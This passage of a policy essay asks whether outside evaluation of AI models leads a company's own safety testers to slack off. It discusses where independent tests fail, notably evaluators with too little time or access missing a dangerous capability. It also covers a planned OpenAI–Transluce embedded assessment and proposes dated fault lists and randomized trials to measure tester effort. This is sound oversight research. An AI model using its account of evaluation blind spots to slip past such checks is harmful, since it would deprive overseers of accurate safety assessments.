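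The Forum acknowledges that a reviewer who runs no tests learns how a company intends its safeguards to work, but not necessarily how they work in practice. In its prompt for the Irregular tests, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, and a reviewer reading the prompt would have had no reason to doubt this.

Independent tests fail in other ways. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who get too little time or can't see inside the model may miss a dangerous ability. The company can then cite the clean result as outside support for a release. An evaluator can also retest something the company has already tested well and overlook an area nobody has tested.

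### Whether the company's own testers would do less

A review of the company's reasoning should be the safer of the two, for the same reason as an internal audit, but that depends on what the reviewer looks at. According to the Forum, evaluators who rerun tests usually choose results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Testers who know this have less reason to be careful with the other results. If a badly set up test makes a model score well below a threshold, evaluators may not check the result. They could deal with this by choosing some results at random, as the technicians in Gujarat did with plants.

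Independent tests of the same dangers are more likely to replace the company's effort, for the reasons given earlier. Sometimes replacement is the purpose. The Forum describes a third use of outsiders, supplementation, in which they add expertise or extra staff during busy periods. If a company hires biologists to test for biological risks and its own staff then do less biology, the staff may be spending that time on something they understand better.

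No published study has measured whether either kind of assessment changes what an AI company's own testers do. The second stage of Transluce's work may come closest. OpenAI and Transluce plan an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would see how evaluation results inform release decisions. The other embedded assessments examine models, tests or monitoring systems, but this one would also examine the handover from testers to the people who approve releases. Transluce could find out whether the approver saw the testers' doubts, whether a bad result had ever changed a decision, and whether approvers accepted less thorough internal tests when they knew that an outside laboratory was testing the same model.

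For now the two organisations have only stated an intention. Even with full access, Transluce might struggle to answer the last question, because it would need records from before the outside evaluators arrived. It would also have to publish enough for others to judge the answer, but its current terms stop it from sharing results on models that only OpenAI's staff use.

A company could create the necessary record fairly cheaply. Before the outsiders begin, its own testers would give the board's auditors a dated list of every fault they had found. The outsiders would work without seeing the list, and the auditors would then count how many of the outsiders' findings were already on it. If the outsiders found 20 faults and 14 were already on the list, the testers' detection rate for faults of that kind would be about 70%. If the company repeated the exercise a year later and only eight of 20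 were on the new list, the rate would have fallen to 40%.

With so few faults, even a drop that large could be due to chance, so the auditors would have to combine results from several releases. They would also have to watch for changes in testing methods. Two groups that use the same tools will find the same faults, which makes the company's testers look better than they are. And if the outsiders get better at finding obscure faults, the testers' rate will fall even though they are working as hard as ever.

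A trial would give a clearer answer. Before each release, a company that tests its models in ten areas could have five chosen at random for outside evaluation and tell its testers which five. It would then compare the hours its testers spent on each half and the number of planted faults they found. If the testers did less in the areas that outsiders were going to cover, the company would see the difference within a few releases, without waiting for an accident. The company would also need to record total hours, because testers who moved their time from the covered areas to the others would widen the gap without doing any less work.
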